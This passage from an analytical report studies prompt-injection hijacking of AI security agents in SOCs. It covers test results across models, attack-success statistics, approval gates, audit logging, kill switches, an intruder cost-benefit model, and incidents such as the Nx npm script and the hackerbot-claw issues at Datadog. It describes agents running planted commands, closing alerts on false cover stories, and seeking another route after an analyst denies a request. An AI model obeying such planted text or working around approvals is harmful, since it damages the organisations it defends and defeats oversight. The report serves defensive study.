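To steer an agent, an intruder has to plant text that leads it to make a specific tool call. Shah tested this on agents that debug cloud systems. The agents could read logs and issue commands, which Shah's software intercepted before they took effect. The 32 poisoned texts were meant to trigger actions such as expanding access rights, copying data or running an outside program. Shah tried each text five times on each of eight models, for 160 trials per model.

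| Model | Ran the intruder's exact command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the intruder's exact command when told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
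| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Tenet's results with programming agents, nine in ten for Ghostjacking and 85% for Agentjacking, are as high as the worst model here.

Devstral did something dangerous in more than half the trials, but it ran the command the intruder had written in only about one in six. That might be enough for an intruder who just wants disruption, but one who needs a particular firewall rule changed couldn't rely on it.

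Some agents ran dangerous commands even without an attack. When Shah gave them ten harmless logs, Llama ran a dangerous command in 44% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 18%. Opus's rate on poisoned logs was about the same, so it is weak evidence of the planted text's effect. Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the poisoned logs probably did cause its 19.4% rate, even though it never ran the command the intruder supplied.

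Telling the agents to report their findings and not fix anything, while leaving them the same tools, stopped seven of the eight models from running the planted command. Llama still ran it in three out of ten trials, which is a reason to remove a permission instead of asking a model not to use it. A security agent that can only isolate machines and disable accounts also offers an intruder fewer actions, and Shah notes that the results are an upper bound for agents with more restricted tools.

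Nguyen tested something closer to a security agent, a deployed detection-and-response system in which a model reads logs and changes the firewall without human approval. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity on a machine the SOC monitors. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking", after the engineering term for the part of a system that acts on the world.

Planted text caused a harmful action in three of eight scenarios without defences, and in none with the full defence. In one of the three, the system blocked the network's own gateway. The full defence requires every detail of a privileged action, such as the address to block, to come from a trusted field that software extracted from the log, not from the model's free-text reasoning.

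Eight scenarios on one model and one installation can't give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, three out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%, and none out of eight with a rate as high as 37%. Nguyen presents the work as a case study, and its main value is showing that the whole chain can work on a real system. The gateway case also suggests that causing disruption is easier than gaining something useful, because blocking almost any busy address is disruptive, while helping an intruder usually requires getting one specific address right.

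### Whether newer models resist better

Almost all the evidence about models much stronger than GPT-4o mini comes from general tests of agents that read email, browse the web or write code.

The largest independent source is a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

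Participants could read the whole conversation up to where their text appeared, knew which tool call they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Real intruders rarely have all of this, and Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. They also found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks.

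Anthropic publishes prompt injection results for its Claude models in the system card that accompanies each release. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a zero success rate against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a set of Gray Swan attacks, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. TechFeed gives the single-attempt rates as 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5, and says the test uses 1,130 widely applicable attacks in 28 scenarios. This test replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score.

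Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. VentureBeat reports that a Gray Swan program that adapted its attacks to Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards, and that browsers were far more vulnerable. The 7.03% rate is fourteen times the 0.5% from the fixed collection of attacks. A company that chose the model with the lowest published rate for its security agent could be relying more on differences between the tests than on differences between the models.

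Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a similar spread. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares eleven of them on the same injection, disguised as a message from the user. On two sets of tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never followed the injection, while its predecessor, V4 Flash, followed it 18% and 10% of the time. Inkling 1T followed it 43% and 45% of the time, and adding a short instruction to treat tool results as data cut those rates to 1% and 5%.

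Reflection's own model, Beam, followed the injection about 3% of the time without the added instruction and almost never with it. But in a separate test by Gray Swan, an automated attacker with up to 200 attempts per scenario found a working attack in most scenarios. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), two earlier automated attackers that learned to write injections by trial and error never found one that worked against the leading models, although OpenAI has reported success with its own attacker.

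The best current models probably resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4o mini did. The evidence on cover stories is less reassuring, because Gemini 4 still closed one in six of the attack cases it had correctly kept open before Canale's attacker gave it a false explanation.

A SOC may not use the best model. Nakajima tested mostly open-weight and small models, partly because forensic data can be too sensitive to send to an outside company. Canale tested a small local model for the same reason, and notes that Gemini 4 costs roughly ten times as much per alert as flash-lite. An agent that reads every alert is an obvious place to save money, so some SOCs will presumably run models that are much easier to deceive than the best ones.

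### Trying more than once

Planting text in a log takes little effort, so an intruder can try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 8%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the contest, ten attempts give about a 57% chance of at least one success. At Opus 5's 0.2%, an intruder would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of success.

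Several tests have measured repeated attempts directly, including one on Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one on Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, which VentureBeat describes. In every case the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts:

| Model | Source | One attempt | Several attempts, by the formula | Several attempts, measured |
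|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | Canale | 22% | 86% after 8 | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | Canale | 17% | 53% after 4 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 38% after 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 99% after 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | 17.8% | over 99.9% after 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | TechFeed | 0.2% | 3% after 15 | 2.0% |

An average success rate hides differences between targets. Suppose half of all security agents follow a certain kind of text 16% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 8%, but ten attempts on each agent would succeed against only about 41% of them, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%. After ten failures, the chance that an intruder is facing a vulnerable agent has fallen from 50% to about 15%, so the intruder should probably stop.

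The same cause can also affect many attempts. If the SIEM cuts off one long browser name, it will cut off the others too. Repeating the same text may also produce the same answer. Canale ran a set of 169 alerts through the model twice, on a setting that removes most of the randomness, and each alert got the same verdict both times.

The steady rise in total successes with the number of attempts in the contest doesn't contradict this, because participants could move to another scenario or model when they got stuck. An intruder who wants to change one company's firewall has to steer that company's agent.

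Learning from failures could instead raise the success rate, since a second text can avoid the first one's mistake. That requires feedback, which the contest's participants and Canale's attacker had. Someone writing into a stranger's logs, though, is mostly guessing, apart from what they learned in rehearsal.

Each failure can also expose the intruder. A mistyped console command leaves an ordinary log entry, but a failed hijack leaves text written for a machine in the SOC's own records. In Shah's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 128 of 160 trials (80%) and ran the planted command in 8.8%, so an attempt was about nine times as likely to be detected as to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 72%. The other six models detected far fewer, from 21% for Kimi to none for Llama, so the risk of exposure depends heavily on the model. Models sometimes detected the injection but still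 acted on the text around it, and detection harms the intruder only if the agent reports it and somebody reads the report. Cover stories are harder to recognise as attacks, though they may still name a ticket that doesn't exist.

### Keeping control

Some intruders need more than one action. A ransomware crew that disables protection on a server may find that an analyst has restored it ten minutes later. With a stolen analyst account, the crew would see the change and disable protection again, at least until the SOC locked the account. With a hijacked agent, they would have to notice the change from outside, plant new text and wait for the agent to read it. Even if each action has a 90% chance of success, a sequence of ten succeeds only 35% of the time, with nobody there to correct a step that goes wrong.

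The more practical method is to use one action to get ordinary access. Nakajima demonstrated this with a forensic tool that had administrator rights. Text planted on a compromised Windows computer led the agent to run the attacker's program on a Linux machine, which gave the attacker a remote connection to that machine. Nakajima's talk gives success rates only for hiding evidence, so how often this attack works is unknown. Nakajima says that giving the agent the tool's more limited investigator role prevents this attack, but doesn't stop planted text from hiding evidence or pointing the investigation at an innocent program.

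In Shah's trials, six of the eight models ran code of this sort at least once. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in 29 of 30 trials, Kimi did in 5, and the two Claude models never did. A security agent that can run scripts through the EDR console's remote shell resembles these debugging agents. One that can only isolate machines, disable accounts and block addresses cannot give an intruder a connection, so the intruder would need to hijack it again for every change.

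## What records, approval gates and revocation take back

An intruder who has to hijack an agent again for every change leaves a new set of records for the SOC each time. The SOC can also put an approval gate between the agent's requests and the tools that carry them out, and it can switch the agent off. Each of these measures makes a hijack less useful to the intruder, but only if the SOC has set it up and somebody is paying attention.

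### What an agent's run leaves behind

Suppose the SOC in the 03:00 example kept a complete record of the run in which its agent isolated the factory's log server. The record would contain:

- the alert that started the run, and every log entry the agent fetched, including the planted ones
- the reasoning the model wrote before each step
- each tool call, with its time and target
- each result, such as the EDR console's confirmation of the isolation

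The planted entries are the best evidence. Their wording shows that the intruder wanted the log server cut off, and they came from a particular laptop. Searching the SIEM for similar wording may turn up earlier failed attempts. The intruder could delete the entries on the laptop, but the SIEM already has a copy.

If that laptop is the intruder's only access, the intruder loses a lot, because the SOC will now cut off that access. An outsider who sent the text in a web request has less to lose, because the log will show the address the request came from, which may be a proxy that the intruder never uses again.

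The model's reasoning is less reliable. It can be coherent and still support a wrong verdict, as in Wilson's experiment, so an investigator who starts with the agent's explanation may reach the same wrong conclusion.

A stolen analyst account leaves different traces:

| Question for the investigator | Stolen analyst account | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | Sign-in from a new address or device | Planted text, and the machine or request it came from |
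| What did they want? | Investigator has to infer it from the commands | Often clear from the planted text |
| What did they change? | Commands in the console's log | The same, plus tool calls in the run record |
| What did they see? | Whatever the account opened | Usually nothing |
| Could they tamper with the evidence? | Possibly, if the account's role allows it | Not without separate access to the SIEM |

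The hijack is easier to reconstruct, provided that the SOC keeps both the run record and the raw logs.

### What current products keep

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent is now part of a broader Security Alert Triage Agent, which also handles some cloud and identity alerts in preview. According to Microsoft, the agent records a verdict for every alert, along with an explanation, the supporting evidence and a diagram of the steps it took. It also assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, so an analyst can list everything it has handled. Microsoft keeps that history even if the customer removes the agent. A SOC that finds a planted cover story in June could therefore review the alerts the agent closed in May.

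The text the model received and produced is harder to get. The agent belongs to Security Copilot, Microsoft's set of AI tools for security teams. Microsoft says an administrator has to opt in before Purview, its auditing and compliance platform, stores Security Copilot's activity. Even then, the main audit log holds only metadata, such as when a user entered a prompt. The prompts and responses go to a separate Purview tool, which needs its own permissions and policies. A SOC that has never set this up may not realize it until an incident.

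Microsoft's Copilot products share an audit record format. Microsoft lists fields for each file or other resource that Copilot opened, whether Copilot read or modified it, and whether the attempt succeeded. Another field shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the resource. The records include message IDs but not the text of the messages. A SOC could easily set an alert on the injection field, but the alert would only catch text that the detector recognises. Microsoft's commercial filter did badly in the LogJack tests, though the audit field may rely on a different detector.

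Purview keeps Security Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default. Its premium tier keeps records from Microsoft's identity platform for a year and most others for 180 days, so the record of what a stolen account did on that platform may outlast the record of what an agent read. Intruders typically go undetected for much less time than either period, though some intrusions last far longer.

Records vary more for agents that companies build themselves. Agents built in CrowdStrike's AgentWorks come with execution traces, audit logs and a version history, according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, administrators can turn off the Purview audit logs or stop Purview from keeping users' messages. Purview can also record other companies' AI applications, but customers have to switch this on and pay for it by volume. A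 SOC that connects a model to its tools through a service account may have only the records its own engineers chose to store.

### Copilot's missing entries

Even detailed records can be incomplete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this. An employee planning to leave with company documents could have read them this way without the usual log entry. It could also happen by accident, and Korman found it while testing something else.

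Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" and told Korman that it would finish the fix on 17 August but didn't plan to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the trick after the fix, and this time the audit record included the file. Organisations that used Copilot before the fix may still have incomplete logs without knowing it.

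Copilot in this case was an office assistant, not a security agent, and nobody had hijacked it. But the log's contents seem to have depended on how the model presented its answer, which a hijacker can influence. It is safer for the software around the model to write the log, since that software fetches every file and sends every tool call.

Intruders can reach other machines within minutes, so an analyst who opens the run record the next morning can explain the loss but not prevent it. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports on another Cloud Security Alliance survey from January, of 418 professionals. When an agent steps outside its job, 24% said they only log it, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 11% automatically block it. Even automatic blocking might not stop a hijacked security agent, because isolating a server may be part of its job.

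### Rules that the model can't change

An approval gate acts before the tool carries out the request. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which rules first reject anything on a forbidden list, then approve anything on a safe list, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo them. A SOC might forbid its agent to isolate a domain controller (a server that handles logins for a whole network), let it isolate laptops freely and have it ask an analyst about other servers.

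Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, applied this idea to security agents in a system called Agent-Lock, presented at a workshop on SOC operations in February 2026. Agent-Lock sits between the agent and the tools and treats the agent's requests as untrusted. It has three stages:

1. It removes or neutralises text that looks like instructions in log fields that outsiders can write, and labels each field with its source.
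2. The agent has to submit its request in a fixed format that names the action, the target and the evidence. Rules check the request against the organisation's lists of machines, accounts and approved changes. They also check whether the evidence comes from a source trusted enough to justify the action.
3. Other rules consider the request together with recent ones. They limit how many disruptive actions the agent can take in a given time and refuse any that would cut off monitoring or login systems.

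Agent-Lock then allows the request, blocks it or passes it to a person. In the 03:00 example, the third stage should block the agent's request to isolate the log server, whatever the agent had read, as long as the company had listed that server as part of its monitoring.

Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The cases came from a public dataset of network attacks, reformatted to look like SOC records. Twenty were real threats, 15 were harmless oddities, 10 contained prompt injections and 5 contained forged logs that implicated the organisation's own machines.

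| Result | No guardrails | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats: agent completed a correct response | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless events: agent took a wrong or disruptive action | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Injected or forged logs: agent took a wrong or disruptive action | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Little useful work was lost, but the zeros are uncertain because they cover only 15 different adversarial cases, and running the same case five times adds little evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as 20%. Addington also designed both the rules and the cases. The experiment measured only the second stage, so the rule that would protect the factory's log server is untested.

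The check on where evidence came from was the main defense against injections. Eight of the ten injections got through with the check switched off, and none did with it on. That result is hard to reconcile with the 22% rate for an agent with no guardrails, because eight successes among the 15 adversarial cases would already be 53%. The two tests may have counted different things. The finding that the check helps is more credible than any of the exact rates.

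Nguyen's defence against actuator hijacking also restricts which evidence can justify an action. Two independent projects have now had good results from similar rules, though both tested only a handful of cases.

Addington also proves that a hijacked agent can't disrupt the most critical machines, given certain assumptions:

- The organisation has labelled its critical machines correctly. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the list as critical, to be safe.
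- The tools do exactly what Agent-Lock allowed and nothing else.
- The intruder can alter at most one log record per decision, and can't change the list of machines or Agent-Lock's code.

The guarantee barely depends on the one-record limit, since Agent-Lock blocks the isolation of critical machines whatever the logs contain. The limit matters more for ordinary machines, where the decision depends on evidence. An intruder who controls a host can write dozens of log entries that support each other. Agent-Lock also treats a source as more trustworthy when its evidence proves correct, so a patient intruder might build trust with accurate entries before planting a false one.

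The published rules cover isolating machines, blocking addresses, disabling accounts, stopping programs and changing access lists, but not closing an alert, which is what many cover stories are meant to achieve. A fixed rule can also block the right action. If an intruder really has taken over a domain controller, Agent-Lock won't let the agent isolate it, and somebody has to do it by hand.

The rule checks add an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model takes two to five seconds to respond. Asking a person takes much longer.

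### When the gate is a person

Addington points out that if someone has to review every decision, the agent only makes recommendations. SOCs therefore have to choose which requests go to a person, and that person has to be able to judge them.

Suppose the agent in the 03:00 example asks the night analyst before it isolates the server. The request shows the server's name and the agent's reason, which came from the planted text. It doesn't mention that the SIEM will stop receiving the factory's logs, or that all the evidence against the server came from one laptop, and the analyst needs to know both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with approving agents' actions, because the information needed to judge an action may be outside the request. It also cites research showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised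 agent to deceive them.

Approvers also get tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, partly because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

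These studies are about people who write software, and security analysts may be more suspicious. But analysts also learn to close noisy alerts quickly, and they may treat approval requests the same way. An intruder could encourage this by triggering a series of harmless alerts that each lead to a reasonable request, and then prompting the request the attack depends on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks and others that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. It also cites a more encouraging finding from Anthropic that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often, so some of their attention may have moved elsewhere.

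*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests several remedies, including deliberately slowing down approvals, rotating staff between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. A SOC could, for example, review any server isolation approved within three seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action is reversible, which would help a tired analyst decide which requests to check more carefully. It also notes that agents look for another way to get the same result when someone denies a request. If the night analyst refuses to isolate the log server, the agent might ask to disable the account it runs under, which could have the same effect. The analyst would then have to recognise the second request as a version of the first.

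### Taking access away

What the SOC has to do after it discovers an intruder depends on what the intruder was using:

| Intruder's access | What the SOC has to do | What could let the intruder back in |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst account | Reset the password, end all sessions, and delete API keys and any devices the intruder registered | A key or device that the SOC missed |
| Compromised host | Isolate it and rebuild it from a clean copy | Passwords copied from it, or the original flaw |
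| Agent credential | Revoke it and issue a new one | Whatever exposed the first one |
| Hijacked agent | Switch the agent off, undo its actions and remove the planted text from what it reads | The same text, when the agent starts again |

Switching off an agent is the quickest first step in the table, but changing its key afterwards achieves nothing, because the intruder never had it. The planted text still works if the agent reads it again, and copies may have spread to case notes that other agents use. The SOC also needs that text as evidence, so it has to keep a copy where investigators can find it and the agent can't.

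Microsoft's triage agent can store lessons from analysts' feedback on email alerts and apply them to similar alerts later. If a cover story convinced an analyst to teach the agent that a certain kind of email is harmless, the lesson would outlast the email. Only a Security Administrator can reject lessons, and only one lesson at a time. Removing the agent deletes all its lessons, including the good ones.

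The SOC also has to undo what the agent did. In the Cloudflare attack, switching off the agent would leave the changed DNS records in place, and the company's traffic would keep going to the attacker. If the agent ran a program that gave the intruder a remote connection, as in Nakajima's demonstration, the SOC also has to rebuild the compromised host.

### Kill switches

Several companies brought out controls for stopping agents in 2026. Parth Shah's *The Agentic Kill Switch* (August 2026) introduced one from the security company Straiker. CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on its blog on 3 November. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that an authorised administrator triggers it. The software then stops the agent, prevents it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company's network.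 It records each action. At launch it could stop agents only at the gateway their traffic passes through, but CrowdStrike planned to add the ability to stop them on the machine itself.

Deciding when to use it is harder. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The SOC first has to notice the harm and work out which agent caused it. This is especially difficult with a hijacked security agent, because an isolation made by mistake and one caused by an attacker look alike in the console. SC Media reports that CrowdStrike's wider product, Falcon Guardian, traces an agent's actions from the prompt through the tools it used to the result. That may help, but the trace would have to include text the agent read in a log, not just what a user typed.

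TechRadar describes a Trust3 AI product that can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level. This would be faster than waiting for a person to act, but it might also let an intruder switch off the agent by planting text crude enough for the software to detect, so that even a failed hijack would remove one of the SOC's defences.

### Losing the agent during an incident

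If the SOC locks Dana's account, it loses one analyst until she has a new password. If it switches off an agent that handles every alert, its analysts have to take over that work, possibly while an intruder is moving through the network. CrowdStrike advertises a 70% reduction in manual effort during investigations, based on one customer's assessment. If that figure holds for a particular SOC, switching off the agent would more than triple its analysts' manual work during investigations. A team that cut staff after installing the agent would be even worse off.

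Customers who pause the agent may not have their old automation to fall back on. To set up Microsoft's triage agent, they have to turn off the rules that automatically close the same alerts, because the agent ignores alerts that a rule has already closed. If they then pause the agent, employees' phishing reports will pile up for analysts to read. Turning the rules back on would clear the queue, but it would also close any genuine reports about the intruder's emails.

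A narrower shutdown interrupts less of a security team's work. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a kill switch that can stop a single request, one session, one agent or everything a customer runs. Administrators of Microsoft's triage agent can switch off individual types of alert. A SOC that suspects planted text in its cloud logs could stop the agent from triaging cloud alerts and let it continue with phishing reports.

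The SOC could also take away the agent's response permissions and let it keep investigating. The intruder could still mislead the agent but couldn't make it isolate machines. Analysts would have to isolate machines themselves, which is slower. CrowdStrike's prebuilt agents start this way, limited to information and recommendations until a customer configures them to act.

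## Which intruders gain most, and what has been seen so far

A SOC that takes response permissions away from its agent loses speed during incidents. The staff who make that change could instead spend the week tightening the help desk's rules for password resets. To choose, the SOC needs a rough idea of how much a hijack would add for the intruders it expects. Added gain compares an intruder's best plan that uses a hijack with the best one that doesn't, so the SOC first has to put a value on a plan. A simple formula is:

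net gain = pV − qL − c

Here *p* is the chance that the plan works, *V* is what success is worth to the intruder, *q* is the chance that the SOC notices, *L* is the intruder's loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of trying. An intruder can always do nothing, for a net gain of zero, so a plan with a negative net gain is never the best one.

### One intruder, two plans

Suppose an attacker with no access to a company wants to disrupt it, and can try either to steal an analyst's credentials or to hijack the security agent. The numbers here are assumptions, in arbitrary units.

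| Plan | V | q | L | c | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen analyst account | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 100p − 25 |
| Hijacked agent | 40 | 0.3 | 40 | 1 | 40p − 13 |

A stolen analyst account is more valuable because the intruder can choose each command and see the result. Hijacking the agent takes less effort and sets off no sign-in alerts.

An intruder who is good at impersonating employees might get the account 60% of the time, which nets 35. Hijacking the agent nets 40*p* − 13, which is only 27 even if the hijack never fails, so this intruder does better going after the account.

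A less convincing caller who gets the account 10% of the time nets −15 on average, so not calling is the better choice. Hijacking the agent is then worthwhile if it nets more than zero, which it does if it works more than 32.5% of the time. At 50% it nets 7 on average, all of which is added gain.

The company may have caused this itself by training its help desk. The training raises the added gain of a hijack from 0 to 7, but it also cuts the intruder's best result from 35 to 7. Added gain measures how much the agent contributes to the risk, and it can rise while the company becomes safer overall.

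### What the agent's permissions are worth

The hijack's value of 40 stands for an agent that can isolate machines and disable accounts. The table shows how often a hijack would have to work with other agents, leaving the remaining assumptions alone:

| What the agent can do | Assumed V | To beat doing nothing | To beat the good impersonator's 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close alerts | 10 | Impossible | Impossible |
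| Isolate machines and disable accounts | 40 | 33% | Impossible |
| Run scripts on any machine | 100 | 13% | 48% |
| Run scripts and change the firewall, email and identity platform | 160 | 8% | 30% |

With the last agent, a hijack is worth trying if it works about one time in twelve. Researchers have measured higher success rates on several recent models, though in tests that favour the attacker. Permissions matter so much because they raise *V*, which is multiplied by the chance of success, while the costs stay the same.

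The assumed loss of 40 is the number most open to doubt. It is reasonable for an intruder who plants text on a laptop they control, since the SOC could trace the text and take the laptop away. An outsider who sends a web request through a proxy may lose only that address. If *L* is 2, the hijack in the example needs to work only 4% of the time to beat doing nothing. The lower loss also raises the unconvincing caller's net gain from an account attempt to 4, so the hijack has to work 14% of the time to be the better plan. That is less than half the earlier threshold, so a SOC should expect outsiders to make many low-risk attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

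### Ranking the four starting positions

This example uses a company with a trained help desk, a network that is hard to move through and an agent that can run scripts on any machine. The chances of success are again guesses. The other inputs are unchanged, except that an intruder who already holds an account or credential pays nothing more for it. For the agent credential, *q* is 0.3, because most sign-in alerts don't apply to it.

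| Starting position | Best plan without a hijack | Net gain | Net gain of a hijack | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside | Do nothing | 0 | 7 (p = 0.2) | 7 |
| One compromised host | Move through the network (p = 0.3) | 5 | 22 (p = 0.35) | 17 |
| Analyst account | Use the account (p = 0.9) | 70 | 22 (p = 0.35) | 0 |
| Agent credential | Call the tools directly (p = 0.9) | 78 | 22 (p = 0.35) | 0 |

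An intruder who controls one host gains most from hijacking the agent. They can write more of what the agent reads and choose when to raise the alert that prompts it to investigate, and the agent can reach machines that they can't. If the network were easy to move through and doing so without the agent worked 80% of the time, that plan would net 55 and the hijack would add nothing. The hijack is therefore worth most to this intruder at companies that have done the recommended work to make their networks harder to move through.

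An outsider who loses almost nothing when caught would come close, with an added gain of about 14. There are also far more outsiders. Thousands may send hostile requests to a company's website, but few reach a laptop inside. A SOC whose agent reads web logs and can run scripts should probably give both groups the same priority.

Despite the zeros, the intruders in the last two rows have the highest net gains in the table, and protecting accounts and keys deserves more effort than preventing hijacks that those intruders don't need. The account also has advantages that the numbers only partly reflect. CrowdStrike describes a case from mid-2025 in which Scattered Spider phoned a help desk and, within three hours, was copying the database that holds the company's logins. The group touched only one machine with EDR software on the way.

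### Combining a hijack with other access

In the table, each intruder chooses one plan, but many could use a hijack to support another attack. The good impersonator, for example, nets 35 from the account. The SOC's agent will probably look at the alert about the unfamiliar sign-in, and the sign-in record includes the browser name, which the intruder's computer supplies. If text planted there gets the agent to close the alert, and this lowers the SOC's chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.2, the account would net 60 − 8 − 5 − 1 = 46.

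If the text works only half the time and nobody notices the failures, the average chance of detection is 0.35 and the plan nets 40. That is 5 more than without the hijack, which would be worthless by itself. But if a failed attempt alerts the SOC and raises the chance of detection to 0.9, the plan nets 32, less than it would without the hijack. Permission to close alerts, the least valuable in the earlier table, can therefore help an intruder who already has something to hide, provided that failures go unnoticed.

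A hijack can also yield a credential, as in Tenet's Datadog demonstration, where it exposed cloud keys. An intruder who uses the credential loses the cover of the agent's own session but gains control over what happens next. If that gives the hijack the account's *V* and *q*, it nets 100p − 21. At a 30% success rate, that is a gain of 9, compared with a loss of 1 for the original hijack.

Attackers can sometimes get an agent's credential without persuading the model. In Mandiant's 2025 tests, a flaw in a tool that a chatbot could call gave the testers the API key the agent used to look up service tickets. In another test, they typed a malicious web script into a customer's chatbot. The chatbot displayed it safely, but when they asked for a summary of the application's log, the software opened the raw entry in a browser on the company's side, which gave them access to other cloud resources.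 A model that resists every planted instruction would not have prevented either attack, because the faults were in the software around it.

Datadog found a similar problem in a malicious "skill", a package of instructions that a user can add to Claude Code. When its researchers ran the skill in a controlled test, it sent a GitHub login token to the attacker while the software was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent.

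The third combination starts with a stolen analyst account. The intruder opens the agent's chat window and asks for what they want, much as Mandiant's testers did with the internal coding assistant. They can ask which tools the agent has, see its replies and try again. This isn't strictly a hijack, because the agent is following instructions from an authorised account.

An intruder who already controls an analyst's account gains only what the agent can do and the account can't. An approval gate helps only if someone else approves the agent's actions. If the SOC lets the analyst who started a run also approve its actions, the intruder can approve their own request. The chat history will show the request under the analyst's name, which is clearer evidence than most console commands leave.

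### The 90 organisations

In the press release for its annual threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) said that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools "at more than 90 organizations". MeriTalk, an American government-technology news site, wrote that attackers had exploited more than 90 organisations in this way. Neither statement shows that intruders hijacked dozens of security agents.

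The report describes a different kind of attack. In August 2025, someone uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The packages contained a script that used AI tools already on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers running this code.

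The figure counts customers whose machines ran the script, and the report doesn't include how often the AI tools followed the script's instructions. The tools were command-line assistants on people's own machines, not agents that investigate alerts. The thief already had a program running on each machine before any AI tool was used, so each case was a compromised host with an assistant the thief could instruct. An ordinary script could have searched for the same passwords, but letting a model write the commands may have saved the thief some work and made the theft harder for antivirus software to recognise.

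The same report does describe one attempt on a defensive system, in which attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI that sorted suspicious messages. CrowdStrike considers this an experiment and says such techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale.

### Two bug reports at Datadog

A better-documented attempt targeted Datadog on 27 February 2026. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes it from the company's side. The attacker was a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5.

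Datadog publishes the code of its monitoring software, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request). An agent built on Claude reads each new issue and works out which team should handle it. Hackerbot-claw filed two issues within 20 minutes, both containing text that was presented as part of a security test and told the agent to abandon its instructions. The attacker tried to get the agent to label every open issue with the attacker's name in one, and to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code in the other. The text mentioned some of the agent's defensive instructions, so the attacker had probably read them, which is usually possible when the repository is public.

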